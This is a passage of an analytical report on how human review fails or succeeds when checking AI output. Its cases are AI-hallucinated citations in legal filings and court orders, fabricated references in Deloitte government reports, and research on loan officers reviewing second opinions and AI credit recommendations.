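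The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, assumed the new version was accurate and filed it without reading it or having the clerk check it again. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that were either missing from the rulings they cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

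### Two court orders that skipped review

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sets out what the defence lawyers found. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements they were not alleged to have made, attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and said that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed. Neals had the opinion removed the day after the lawyers wrote to him and issued a new one in August.

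On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that, according to MeriTalk, paused a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The order misquoted the law and referred to people who had no part in the case, two of the errors listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate replaced the order three days later.

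Both judges answered Grassley's questions in October, in letters to the Administrative Office of the US Courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His ban on generative AI had been spoken, and he has since put it in writing. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file. He did not describe this as a breach of any rule.

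Both judges wrote that every draft opinion normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the law clerks verify. They also wrote that in each case somebody put an early, AI-assisted draft on the public docket before that review had taken place. The judges are the only source for this, and their letters, written a day apart, explain it in almost the same sentences, so the two accounts may not be independent. Grassley had asked Neals to describe the human review of the opinion before its release. Neither judge explained who posted the draft, why that person mistook it for the final version, or whether the judge himself had read it.

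These orders are poor evidence that reviewers become less careful with AI drafts, because the judges say no reviewer had looked at them. AI might still have contributed by producing early drafts without the usual gaps and notes, which are easier to mistake for finished opinions. But neither judge suggests this happened, and people uploaded the wrong file long before generative AI.

The judges' remedies mostly improve the review they already had. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk must now independently review each draft before he sees it, and staff must attach printouts of all cited cases to the final version. Neals has strengthened his multi-level review and put his AI policy in writing. More review doesn't help if somebody posts a draft before the review starts. Wingate's printout requirement might help, because a draft without printouts is visibly not the final version. A maker-checker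 system like those banks use for payments would address the risk of early posting more directly.

### How much haste the documents show

It is tempting to blame all of this on deadlines, but none of the lawyers' or judges' quoted explanations does so.

Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion, so the urgency of the case is on record. But Dietderich wrote that lawyers had not followed the policy and that reviewers had missed the errors. In the quoted parts of his letter, he doesn't say they were short of time. That doesn't rule it out, since a firm might well prefer not to tell a judge that it rushed.

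In the State Farm case, the only hint of time pressure is that the lawyers were preparing for a trial scheduled for October. Robinson's reported explanation is about what she thought the software did, and a lawyer with plenty of time could have made the same mistake. Neals mentions no urgency, and there is little reason to assume any in a case that began in 2021.

The evidence of haste is strongest for Wingate's order, but haste is still only a reasonable inference. Courts grant temporary restraining orders because a party can't wait, and this one was issued on a Sunday, 20 July 2025. Wingate also writes that he manages "a very busy docket", but he mentions this in his closing paragraph, after naming "a lapse in human oversight" as the root cause.

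The Straits Times article states that time pressure is making the problem worse, and cites a database of AI hallucination cases as the source. The database has no column for workload or deadlines, so any support for the claim presumably comes from what lawyers told judges after being caught. Experiments that vary the time available are a far better test of the effect of time pressure than these excuses.

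### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, compiled that database, and almost every article on the subject cites it. It listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 12 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI, which downloaded the data that day. That is roughly triple the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in late December, less than ten months earlier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 in November and notes that most cases involve people representing themselves.

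Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries in the database, of which 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. People without lawyers usually have no second reader, so their cases provide no evidence about professional review. The lawyers' entries, which are the ones relevant to law firms, rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But the database doesn't record whether anyone reviewed a document before filing or how large the firm was, so readers can't distinguish a solo lawyer's entry from that of a firm with a citation-checking department.

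Charlotin generally adds an entry only when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on hallucinated material. He makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. He does not claim to track all fake citations. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy about a single day's entries, gives three reasons to expect an undercount: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention many of those they do notice, and most American rulings come from state trial courts whose decisions are hard to search.

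The rise since 2023 could have several causes. Lawyers use AI more, which would produce more errors even if review stayed as good as before. Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for, and volunteers send cases to Charlotin. A decline in review might have contributed, but the totals don't show whether it did.

The entries can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defective drafts reviewers stopped. The count is consistent with lawyers checking very well or hardly checking at all. Even if the 587 American entries included every defective AI draft that got past a lawyer, reviewers would have caught about 41% if there were 1,000 defective drafts in total and 99% if there were 60,000.

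Even entries that seem clear are open to interpretation. Mondaq reported in June that nearly 600 entries worldwide involved lawyers and that more than 460 of these had led to professional sanctions. Vaquill AI's October count included only 116 professional sanctions among the 587 American entries. Cases from other countries can't account for a gap that large, so the two must be counting different things as a sanction. The tool field contains only "Implied" or "Unidentified" for most of the American lawyers' entries, so the database is a poor guide to which products are dangerous.

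### Bad lawyering or a misleading tool

Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, has interviewed more than 40 senior legal professionals about AI in law firms. "A lot of this is just bad lawyering," she told Mondaq, because lawyers are trained to check their sources and read the cases they cite. Maurice Allen, a recruiter who used to practise at several large firms, calls such checking basic quality control. Judge Scott Schlegel, who sits on an American Bar Association task force on AI, told the Straits Times that lawyers should do their job and read the cases.

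The law supports this view. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a court as saying that no filing should contain a citation, from generative AI or any other source, that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Lawyers who followed that rule would catch every invented case, however convincing it looked. They would have caught the ones in the State Farm filings and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion.

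Other lawyers put more weight on how the tools affect their users. Jacob Turner, a barrister who specialises in AI, sees a risk that users become "too comfortable". Charlotin points out that the fixed format of legal citations makes them easy for a system to imitate, and that no lawyer knows every past case. Brinsa similarly argues that lawyers have trusted Westlaw for decades and may, without deciding to, extend some of that trust to an AI tool that sits beside the same documents and uses the same vocabulary.

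The two camps disagree about prevention, but not much about blame. DeStefano and Allen mostly address who is at fault, and nobody in the other camp thinks a persuasive chatbot excuses a lawyer from reading the cases. If the cause is ordinary carelessness, discipline and training should work about as well as they ever did. If AI drafts make careful people careless, firms will need a process that doesn't depend on the reviewer feeling suspicious.

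The State Farm case gives the strongest support for blaming the tool, because Robinson described a specific false belief about what the software had done, although she had reason to offer that explanation. The Sullivan & Cromwell case better supports blaming the lawyers, since the firm's reviewers also missed manual errors. But the firm already had the training and written rules that people usually recommend after a failure, and they did not prevent this one. Michael Evans, a reputation consultant, told Mondaq that the real risk is "the gap between policy and practice". He also has some sympathy for junior lawyers, who are the most likely to be asked to use AI and the least likely to spot a subtle error.

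Boies Schiller Flexner, which caught Sullivan & Cromwell's mistakes, had itself apologised in September 2025 for AI-generated citation errors in a case involving the Church of Scientology, Mondaq reports. That makes incompetence a less convincing explanation for missed errors, though the lawyers involved may have been different people, and one example in each direction proves little. An opponent has a motive to find errors that an internal reviewer lacks, because each false citation helps the opponent's client, while a colleague who finds one has more work to do before the deadline.

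Opponents also found the errors in State Farm's filings and in both judges' orders. In litigation, an opponent is motivated to look for errors, which is one reason lawyers' AI mistakes are so well documented. A bank's credit memo or a compliance report usually has no such reader, so the same kind of error could go unnoticed.

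## Deloitte's compliance review for the Australian government

Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, reviewed the software that penalises Australian welfare recipients, and it had no opponent checking its work. Its report, delivered in July 2025, cited books that do not exist, which became known only because an academic read the published version closely. The government has since released much of the correspondence, including a list of what the client checked just before delivery.

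### What the department commissioned

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the Australian government pauses or stops payments to jobseekers who miss requirements such as appointments. Software applies many of these penalties. InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts* reports that the department in charge had already repaid A$1.2 million to almost 1,300 people whom it may have penalised illegally because of IT faults. Natalie James, the department's most senior official, was no longer satisfied that some of the programs operated lawfully.

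The department engaged Deloitte on 23 December 2024 to carry out an independent assurance review for about A$440,000. In such a review, an outside examiner gathers evidence so that others can rely on the conclusion without redoing the work. According to Austaxpolicy, this one focused on whether a reader could trace the rules in the software to the underlying law and policies. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a fuller Final Report dated 4 July.

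Deloitte could not provide assurance that the system worked reliably or produced lawful outcomes, according to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a statement by the welfare advocacy body ACOSS.

### The errors and who found them

*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) credits Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, with exposing the errors. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law show that a journalist raised four of them with officials on 22 August 2025. Two were references to books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, who confirmed that neither book exists. The third was a reference to an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that also appeared not to exist, and the fourth gave the wrong title for an article by Terry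 Carney.

Five days later the journalist asked about Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case on "robodebt", the government's earlier automated scheme for raising welfare debts. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order, but the order contains neither those paragraphs nor those sentences. Deloitte had also misspelt the judge's name and cited the case under the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

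After the first enquiry, staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked the footnotes one by one. They flagged about a third of the roughly 140 entries for the Final Report. Many of the faults were small, such as a misspelt name or a missing co-author, but in about twenty entries the staff could not find the source or noted that it did not exist. The check was inconsistent, even though the staff knew the document was faulty. Five footnotes in the Final Report gave the wrong number for the same Ombudsman's report, and the staff caught the mistake in three of them but marked the other two "Accurate".

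A reader can still find a source if the footnote gives the wrong year, but not if the book was invented. The Amato errors extended to the body of the report, where Deloitte later had to revise its summary of the case. Rudge considered this the most serious problem. In AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he describes it as misstating the law to a government that relies on the report.

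The Carney article is real, but Deloitte and the journalist disagreed about whether it supports the recommendation for modular software that Deloitte cited it for. The journalist objected that Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the objection misguided and replied that modular software would leave more room for human judgement. Correcting the title does not settle that dispute, and the department's check would not have settled it either, because staff mostly recorded whether a source existed and matched its description.

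None of these errors is a mistaken finding about the software itself.

### What Deloitte disclosed about AI

Deloitte used AI for two purposes. The first was to help analyse the code, using a tool built on an OpenAI model and run on the department's own systems. The department had agreed to this in advance, but the original report didn't mention it.

Deloitte described the second use in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which was considering whether the affair was a significant event under the contract. At the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of Amato and complete and format citations. Deloitte blamed these tools for the false citations and claimed that the employment department had been told the cause.

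Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed that six days later. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. In its first written reply, on 22 August, Deloitte had also said the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". By her account, the firm had since acknowledged that it broke its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

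The department published a corrected report on 3 October. On its website, it mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), although Deloitte had also rewritten the Amato summary. The new methodology section disclosed the code-analysis tool. Deloitte's list of changes did not include a disclosure of the second use of AI, which it had blamed for the errors. A reader of the corrected report could therefore easily connect the false citations with the code analysis. Rudge apparently did, since he told Tadros and Karp that "the core analysis was done by an AI".

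Deloitte's account to the Finance Department is more limited and more convenient for the firm, because it confines the damage to formatting, but it leaves some things unexplained. Deloitte says that staff gave the tool a complete list of sources. If so, anyone who compared the output with the list would have noticed the invented books. The replacement references are also odd. Deloitte replaced one of the Crawford books with a real chapter that she co-wrote, with the same publisher and year, and an AI tool could well have garbled that reference. But it replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with one about the structure of the information commissioner's office and added a paper by two other people, which looks more like a search for new support than the correction of a citation.

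### Three checks before publication

The drafting team checked the AI output first. Like Sullivan & Cromwell, Deloitte had trained its people to verify AI output, and it told the Finance Department that staff had reviewed the output before using it. This review corrected some errors and missed others. Deloitte did not say who did the review, how long it took or how many errors it caught, so its detection rate is unknown.

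Less is known about the firm's own quality review. In Deloitte (2025), a letter of apology dated 14 October, chief executive Joanne Gorton wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". She did not name the processes. Her letter is consistent with the earlier one if the team looked over the AI output and nobody more senior did. Alternatively, a partner may have approved the text before staff ran the citations through the tools, as Lawyer A in Cork v Smith edited a letter after both supervisors had approved it. But one of the invented Crawford books was already in the second footnote of the June statement, so the firm had another 16 days to find it before issuing the Final Report.

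Accounts conflict about what went wrong inside Deloitte. An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that an internal review found human error was to blame and reached no conclusion about misuse of AI, but the firm blamed the AI tools in its letter to the Finance Department. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (amediadragon, 2025), a blog's copy of an Australian Financial Review article, cites another unnamed source who said the responsible partner was retiring from the firm. James told senators that she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff but that she did not know how many.

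The last check was client acceptance. The released emails show that on Tuesday 1 July, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a timetable for final comments by the end of Wednesday, edits on Thursday and delivery on Friday. The email listed 12 "initial formatting issues" with the footnotes and references, of which nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers.

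Somebody had evidently clicked on links as far as footnote 138 and noticed stray spaces in the web addresses. The citations to the invented books and the supposed Adams article had no links, so this check could not catch them. The check helped Deloitte make the report look more finished but did not establish whether the sources existed.

One email doesn't prove that nobody at the department read the report for substance. Officials who knew the software may have tested the findings against their own experience, and it is unclear what other comments they sent. The timetable gives some evidence of haste, but it covers only the final edits to a six-month project. A client also has a good reason to hold back, because a review is no longer independent if the client rewrites its conclusions. But officials could have looked up a sample of the books cited in the footnotes without influencing any finding.

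The contract gave the department some leverage, because the final instalment was payable for a report that met professional quality standards. Rishniw asked for that instalment back, and Deloitte repaid the A$97,587, about 22% of its fee. In December the Finance Department was still investigating whether Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the Finance Department was also reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers.

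### Whether the substance stood

Deloitte reaffirmed every finding and recommendation when it sent the corrected report, and the department's spokesman said the substance was unchanged. Rudge thinks readers can no longer trust the recommendations.

Deloitte can reasonably argue that deleting an invented book on administrative law doesn't alter what its reviewers saw in the code. Its main findings concerned code, internal documents and interviews, and many footnotes refer to numbered records of these that it holds on file. Austaxpolicy notes that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the same framework and found that agencies had cancelled payments unlawfully. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* makes Deloitte's general verdict more believable, but it dealt with those cancellations and the safeguards around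 them, and doesn't confirm that the firm traced each rule correctly.

Outsiders can't open the records held on file, so they could check only the published sources, and many of those failed. An auditor who found several false invoices in a sample would not assume that the rest were fine, particularly if the same people had prepared them.

Deloitte responded with a full review of both documents under its Chief Risk Officer, which it called independent. The review was independent of the project team at most, and the Finance Department later asked whether it was even that. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the corrected report on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the page that carries the current version, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The department did not specify the corrections in its notice.

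If Deloitte could remove more than a dozen references without affecting any conclusion, as it claimed, those references had not been supporting the conclusions. Rudge described them as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read. Such references may be harmless in a background footnote, but they made the original report look better supported than it was.

The value of a correct conclusion without its support depends on how the reader uses it. If Deloitte reports that a rule in the code has no basis in the Social Security Act, the department's programmers and lawyers can confirm this by checking the code against the Act, so a false footnote does them little harm. The invented quotation from Amato is more dangerous because a reader might reuse it. An official who copied it into legal advice would be in the same position as Pinsent Masons, even if the quotation described the law fairly.

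Evidence matters most for the overall verdict, because James already suspected that the system was acting unlawfully. She was paying for evidence she could use to decide what to do about it and to defend that decision before the Senate or a court. Without that evidence, even a correct verdict would have left her roughly where she was in December 2024. Deloitte probably had real evidence for most of its findings, but the false citations gave readers a reason to doubt this, and the firm could remove that doubt only by letting someone else inspect the files.

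### A health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a C$1.6 million plan to guide ten years of health-care hiring in Newfoundland and Labrador. The provincial government published the plan in May 2025. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, a November 2025 investigation by The Independent, a local news outlet, found that it cited research papers that do not exist. VOCM, a local broadcaster, reported that at least four citations appeared to be false. Deloitte again stood by its recommendations, and Canadian Accountant reports that it later admitted the false citations came from using AI.

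The 526-page report for the province contained four false citations, fewer than the Australian report, but its conclusions depended on them more. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte drew on made-up papers for conclusions in cost-effectiveness analyses. CTV News identifies one of them as a supposed journal article on the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers inside the province instead of overseas. A government choosing between those policies needs that comparison. Unless Deloitte had other evidence, the conclusion has no basis without the citation, so the claim that the report's substance stands is harder to accept than it was for the Australian code review.

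The province also responded differently, asking Deloitte to check all the citations itself and report back. In January 2026, it introduced new forms and templates for government contracts. In a letter of 28 May 2026, reported by Canadian Accountant, the provincial accounting body said it could not investigate a complaint because the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a separate legal entity from Deloitte LLP.

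## Second opinions on loans, before and with AI advice

Review is easier to study in lending than in consultancy reports like Deloitte's. Borrowers either repay or default, so a researcher can compare loans that a second person reviewed with similar loans that had no second review. In the best such study, which predates generative AI, a second opinion cut defaults by more than half. Evidence on people who review AI recommendations is newer and much more mixed.

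### A bank's rule for second approvals

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) used about 75,000 mortgage applications to estimate what risk managers contributed at a major European bank. An earlier version of the paper (Berg, 2014) describes the bank's procedure. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and software calculated a credit rating (1 was the best) and a loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the property's value). If these figures were good enough, the loan officer could approve the application alone. Riskier applications also needed a risk manager's approval, and the bank rejected the worst, fewer than 1%, outright.

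The bank gave the two employees opposing incentives. It rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent, while risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. The risk managers never spoke to borrowers. They worked from electronic copies of the documents, such as the income statement and the property appraisal, and questioned the loan officer by email or phone. They usually decided within a day or two.

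Berg gives examples of their decisions. One risk manager refused a loan after noticing that the application counted the rent from a flat twice. Another refused a couple who wanted to buy an old house, because nobody had budgeted for its refurbishment. In a third case, a young couple on fixed-term contracts wanted €500,000 and had no savings to put in. The risk manager asked for CVs, saw top grades from top universities, and approved the loan. These reviewers checked figures against documents, looked for omissions and asked for evidence missing from the file.

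The risk managers saw only the riskier applications, so a simple comparison of default rates would understate the effect of their work. Of the loans they approved, 3.18% defaulted within two years, against 2.81% of those that loan officers approved alone. Berg instead used a change in the bank's rule. Until April 2009, a loan needed a second approval only if it exceeded the value of the property. From May 2009, the bank also required one for borrowers with weaker ratings who wanted to borrow most of the property's value. For loans of between 90% and 100% of that value, default rates changed as follows.

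| Borrower's rating | Second approval | Defaults, Feb 2008–Apr 2009 | Defaults, May 2009–Sep 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | Never required | 5.26% | 3.42% |
| 5 | Never required | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 | Required from May 2009 | 14.15% | 2.54% |
| 7 | Required from May 2009 | 17.44% | 3.46% |
| 8 | Required from May 2009 | 15.97% | 4.84% |

Defaults fell in every row, partly because the economy was improving, but they fell much further where the bank had introduced a second approval. Berg first used difference-in-differences, a method that attributes the extra fall to the risk managers. It assumes that both groups of borrowers would otherwise have followed the same trend. Berg checked that their trends matched before May 2009 and that the extra fall happened suddenly around that date. By this method, review cut the odds of default by almost 60%.

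His second method, regression discontinuity, compares borrowers on either side of the threshold. Before the rule changed, borrowers rated 6 defaulted more often than those rated 5. Afterward they defaulted less often, although the bank's own software rated them as riskier. Berg estimates that review cut the odds of default at the threshold by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points. The ratings come in whole steps, so borrowers rated 5 and 6 are less similar than this method ideally requires. Still, the reversal is hard to explain without the second approval.

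Loan officers might also have avoided review by adjusting an applicant's figures. This was a realistic worry, since *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* reports widespread manipulation of the data that loan officers entered into a rating model. When Berg used the figures officers first entered to determine which loans should have gone to review, the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

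The reason the second opinion worked so well is less clear. Risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. If refusals explain the whole effect, Berg's rough estimate is that the refused loans would have defaulted at a rate of 15% over two years, against 2.5% for approved loans. (The formula in his draft gives 10% because it is based on a one-third drop in applications, but 15% fits a refusal rate of 20%.) Risk managers would have had to be very good at picking out bad loans without ever meeting the borrowers.

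Some of the effect may have come from loan officers preparing better applications because they knew somebody would question them. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely caused a rejection, but his presence kept the other side honest. DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, a discussion of Berg's paper, calls the results large and very robust but wants to know more about what explains them. Berg argues that the risk managers' superior expertise isn't the explanation, because review helped just as much when the loan officer was experienced. However, he measured experience by how many applications the loan officer had handled in the past year, which doesn't show how much the risk managers knew.

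### Fair and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human oversight would stop a discriminatory AI from producing discriminatory decisions. The AI gave a recommendation, and a person then decided. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

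The researchers first paid 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, they received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and then chose how much to pay back. On average, they returned 108 units. The researchers used this data to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" one used gender and nationality in its predictions, and the "fair" one left both out.

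Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed or how much that applicant had repaid. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. People with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, so "Male" might have two pluses beside it and "Female" two minuses. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

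The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which favoured men and Germans. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias over nationality did not decrease. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The overseers didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The Commission's summaries of the experiment can give different impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the AI was fair. Both statements are true, because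 the overseers gave both AIs a little weight, which was enough to change who got the job or the loan.

Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it would do better, and they found no automation bias. They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. This conclusion calls for some caution, because personal preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The AI neither removed people's existing biases nor strengthened them.

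These professionals had a warning about the discrimination and could see the grade for gender on the screen, whereas a reviewer who misses an invented insolvency rule may have no idea that anything is wrong. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that they did not react more partly because they saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Telling people about a flaw may not be enough unless someone also makes them responsible for correcting it.

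### A power to refuse and a recommendation to follow

These two studies can't show that human review worked before AI and stopped working afterwards. The Joint Research Centre did not test how professionals respond to the same recommendation from a colleague, and Berg's risk managers never saw AI advice. The tasks were also very different, and how much of a windfall a stranger hands back is a poor guide to whether a family can pay a mortgage for ten years.

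The studies help explain what a useful second opinion needs. Both groups could disagree, the risk managers by refusing a loan and the professionals by picking the applicant with the lower grade. But the risk managers also had a reason to look for problems, because their job was to refuse bad loans, and a loan officer who wanted a loan had to answer their questions. The professionals had to make the decision themselves and had no particular duty to challenge the AI.

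The other big difference was access to evidence. The risk manager could open the income statement and find the rent that the application had counted twice. The professionals saw only the same six characteristics of each applicant that the generic AI had used. They could disagree about how much a characteristic should matter, but they had no way to find out that the AI had got one wrong. Overseers in that position mostly replace the AI's weighting with their own, so it is not surprising that this failed to improve the professionals' earnings.

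Berg's risk managers weren't fully independent of the first opinion, since an application only reached them if a loan officer wanted to lend. Each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager, so the risk managers could learn which officers' assurances to trust. Anchoring may also have affected them. They apparently did well despite knowing that the loan officer wanted to lend, which suggests that reviewers can still do a good job after seeing a recommendation if they have the documents, the time and a reason to doubt.

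### How often loan officers overrule AI

Recent field studies offer more evidence on whether overrides help than on how common they are. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. The company's AI assesses each application and produces a due-diligence report that recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. Among about 18,500 sampled loans that officers approved in 2024, the AI had recommended refusing 60.9%.

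These officers were clearly not rubber-stamping. But the 60.9% override rate covers only approved loans, not all of the company's decisions. The sample leaves out every application the officer refused, whether the AI had recommended refusal or approval. If the company approved only a small fraction of applications, the overall override rate could be far lower.

It is unclear whether the overrides made money. According to the introduction to the April 2026 draft, the officers added to profit on average, but the results later in the draft show that their decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, while the researchers calculate that following the AI would have earned 13,377. The officers did better on 52% of loans, but a few very bad decisions pulled their average down. Chen and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. The profit from following the AI is also hypothetical. According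 to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a set of slides on the study, the researchers assume that default risk would have been similar under the AI's terms. For loans the AI would have refused, they assume that the company would have lent the money at the previous month's average interest rate. These assumptions matter a great deal when most of the approved loans are ones the AI would have refused.

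The officers did better when their notes contained information that the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help with repayments or the explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse when they had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, which gave them a reason to be lenient. They also did worse during the busiest hours of the day and on working days around national holidays, which the researchers treat as signs of mental fatigue. This is some of the most direct field evidence that workload weakens review of AI recommendations. It is not conclusive, because the company assigned applications randomly to officers but not to times of day, and people who apply at busy times may differ from other applicants.

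In July 2024, the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. Afterwards, officers made better use of what they learned in interviews, but the harm associated with fatigue grew. The Chinese results suggest that incentives do not help much with tiredness and may make its effects worse, although Berg's study might lead a bank to expect better incentives to improve review.

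Other studies are more favourable to human reviewers. LendingClub, an American online lender, selects some borrowers at random for human verification, which allows a fairer comparison than if staff chose the suspicious ones. *Second Opinions*, a study of its data, found that verified borrowers were charged higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles on paper. The reviewers' changes also helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI predicted. A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, but the study attributes the result to better screening. In a randomised trial with companies that sell to other businesses on credit, Costello, Down and Mehta gave half the lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, the extra freedom went with a larger reduction in credit risk.

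Tian Lu, of Arizona State University, ran a field experiment in which loan officers reviewed the recommendations of an algorithm that was already very accurate. He explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of cases where people corrected its mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The most useful overrides came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Showing loan officers those reasons barely changed how often they disagreed, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. They refused fewer good borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals. Lu and Zhang describe a separate experiment at an Asian microloan company in *1 + 1 > 2?*. They found that people made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanation.

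Overrides that work well at one company may not work well elsewhere. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on preventing discrimination by AI, cites evidence that most lender overrides are either no better than random or systematically favour groups that already have an advantage. Its worst-case example is a lender who refuses somebody the model would have accepted. A bank that simply encouraged its staff to disagree with the model more often might therefore get more unfair refusals and no fewer defaults.

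### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Suppose a bank's AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 20, so the override rate is 2%. A reviewer who overrides 20 at random also has a rate of 2%, but will probably catch none of the errors. If the bank then buys a model that is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a perfect reviewer's rate falls to 0.1%, close to the 0% of someone who approves everything without reading it.

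Both explanations, a good model and an absent review, can be true at once. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua sets out a formal model in which people have less incentive to pay attention as AI improves. A very good AI can then lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one, because the person stops contributing. The bank would see overrides fall after an upgrade and might reasonably credit the new model, without noticing that its reviewers were also paying less attention.

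This matters most when conditions change. *When Models Fail* (2025) examined automated decisions on car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that their performance, measured by default rates, deteriorated substantially. Reviewers who were paying attention should have overridden such a system more often. An override rate that stayed low in 2020 would therefore have been alarming, even though the same rate would have been reassuring in 2019.

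A bank may sometimes not want its staff to override the system. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a paper on consumer lending, distinguishes between people who are there to correct a system's recommendation and people who are there to be accountable for it. Legal limits on fully automated credit decisions give lenders a reason to include a person even if they expect that person to change very little. In that case, the person's review would not be a second opinion, and a low override rate would be what the lender intended.

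Banks can only partly use loan outcomes to tell good review from absent review. When an officer approves a loan that the AI recommended refusing, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but when the officer refuses a loan that the AI recommended approving, the bank never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. A bank can therefore measure the cost of its officers' leniency much more easily than the cost of their caution. Sending a random sample of applications to human review, as LendingClub does, partly solves this problem. Planting known errors gives a quicker answer, since the bank doesn't have to wait two years for borrowers to default.

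### From recommendations to written credit memos

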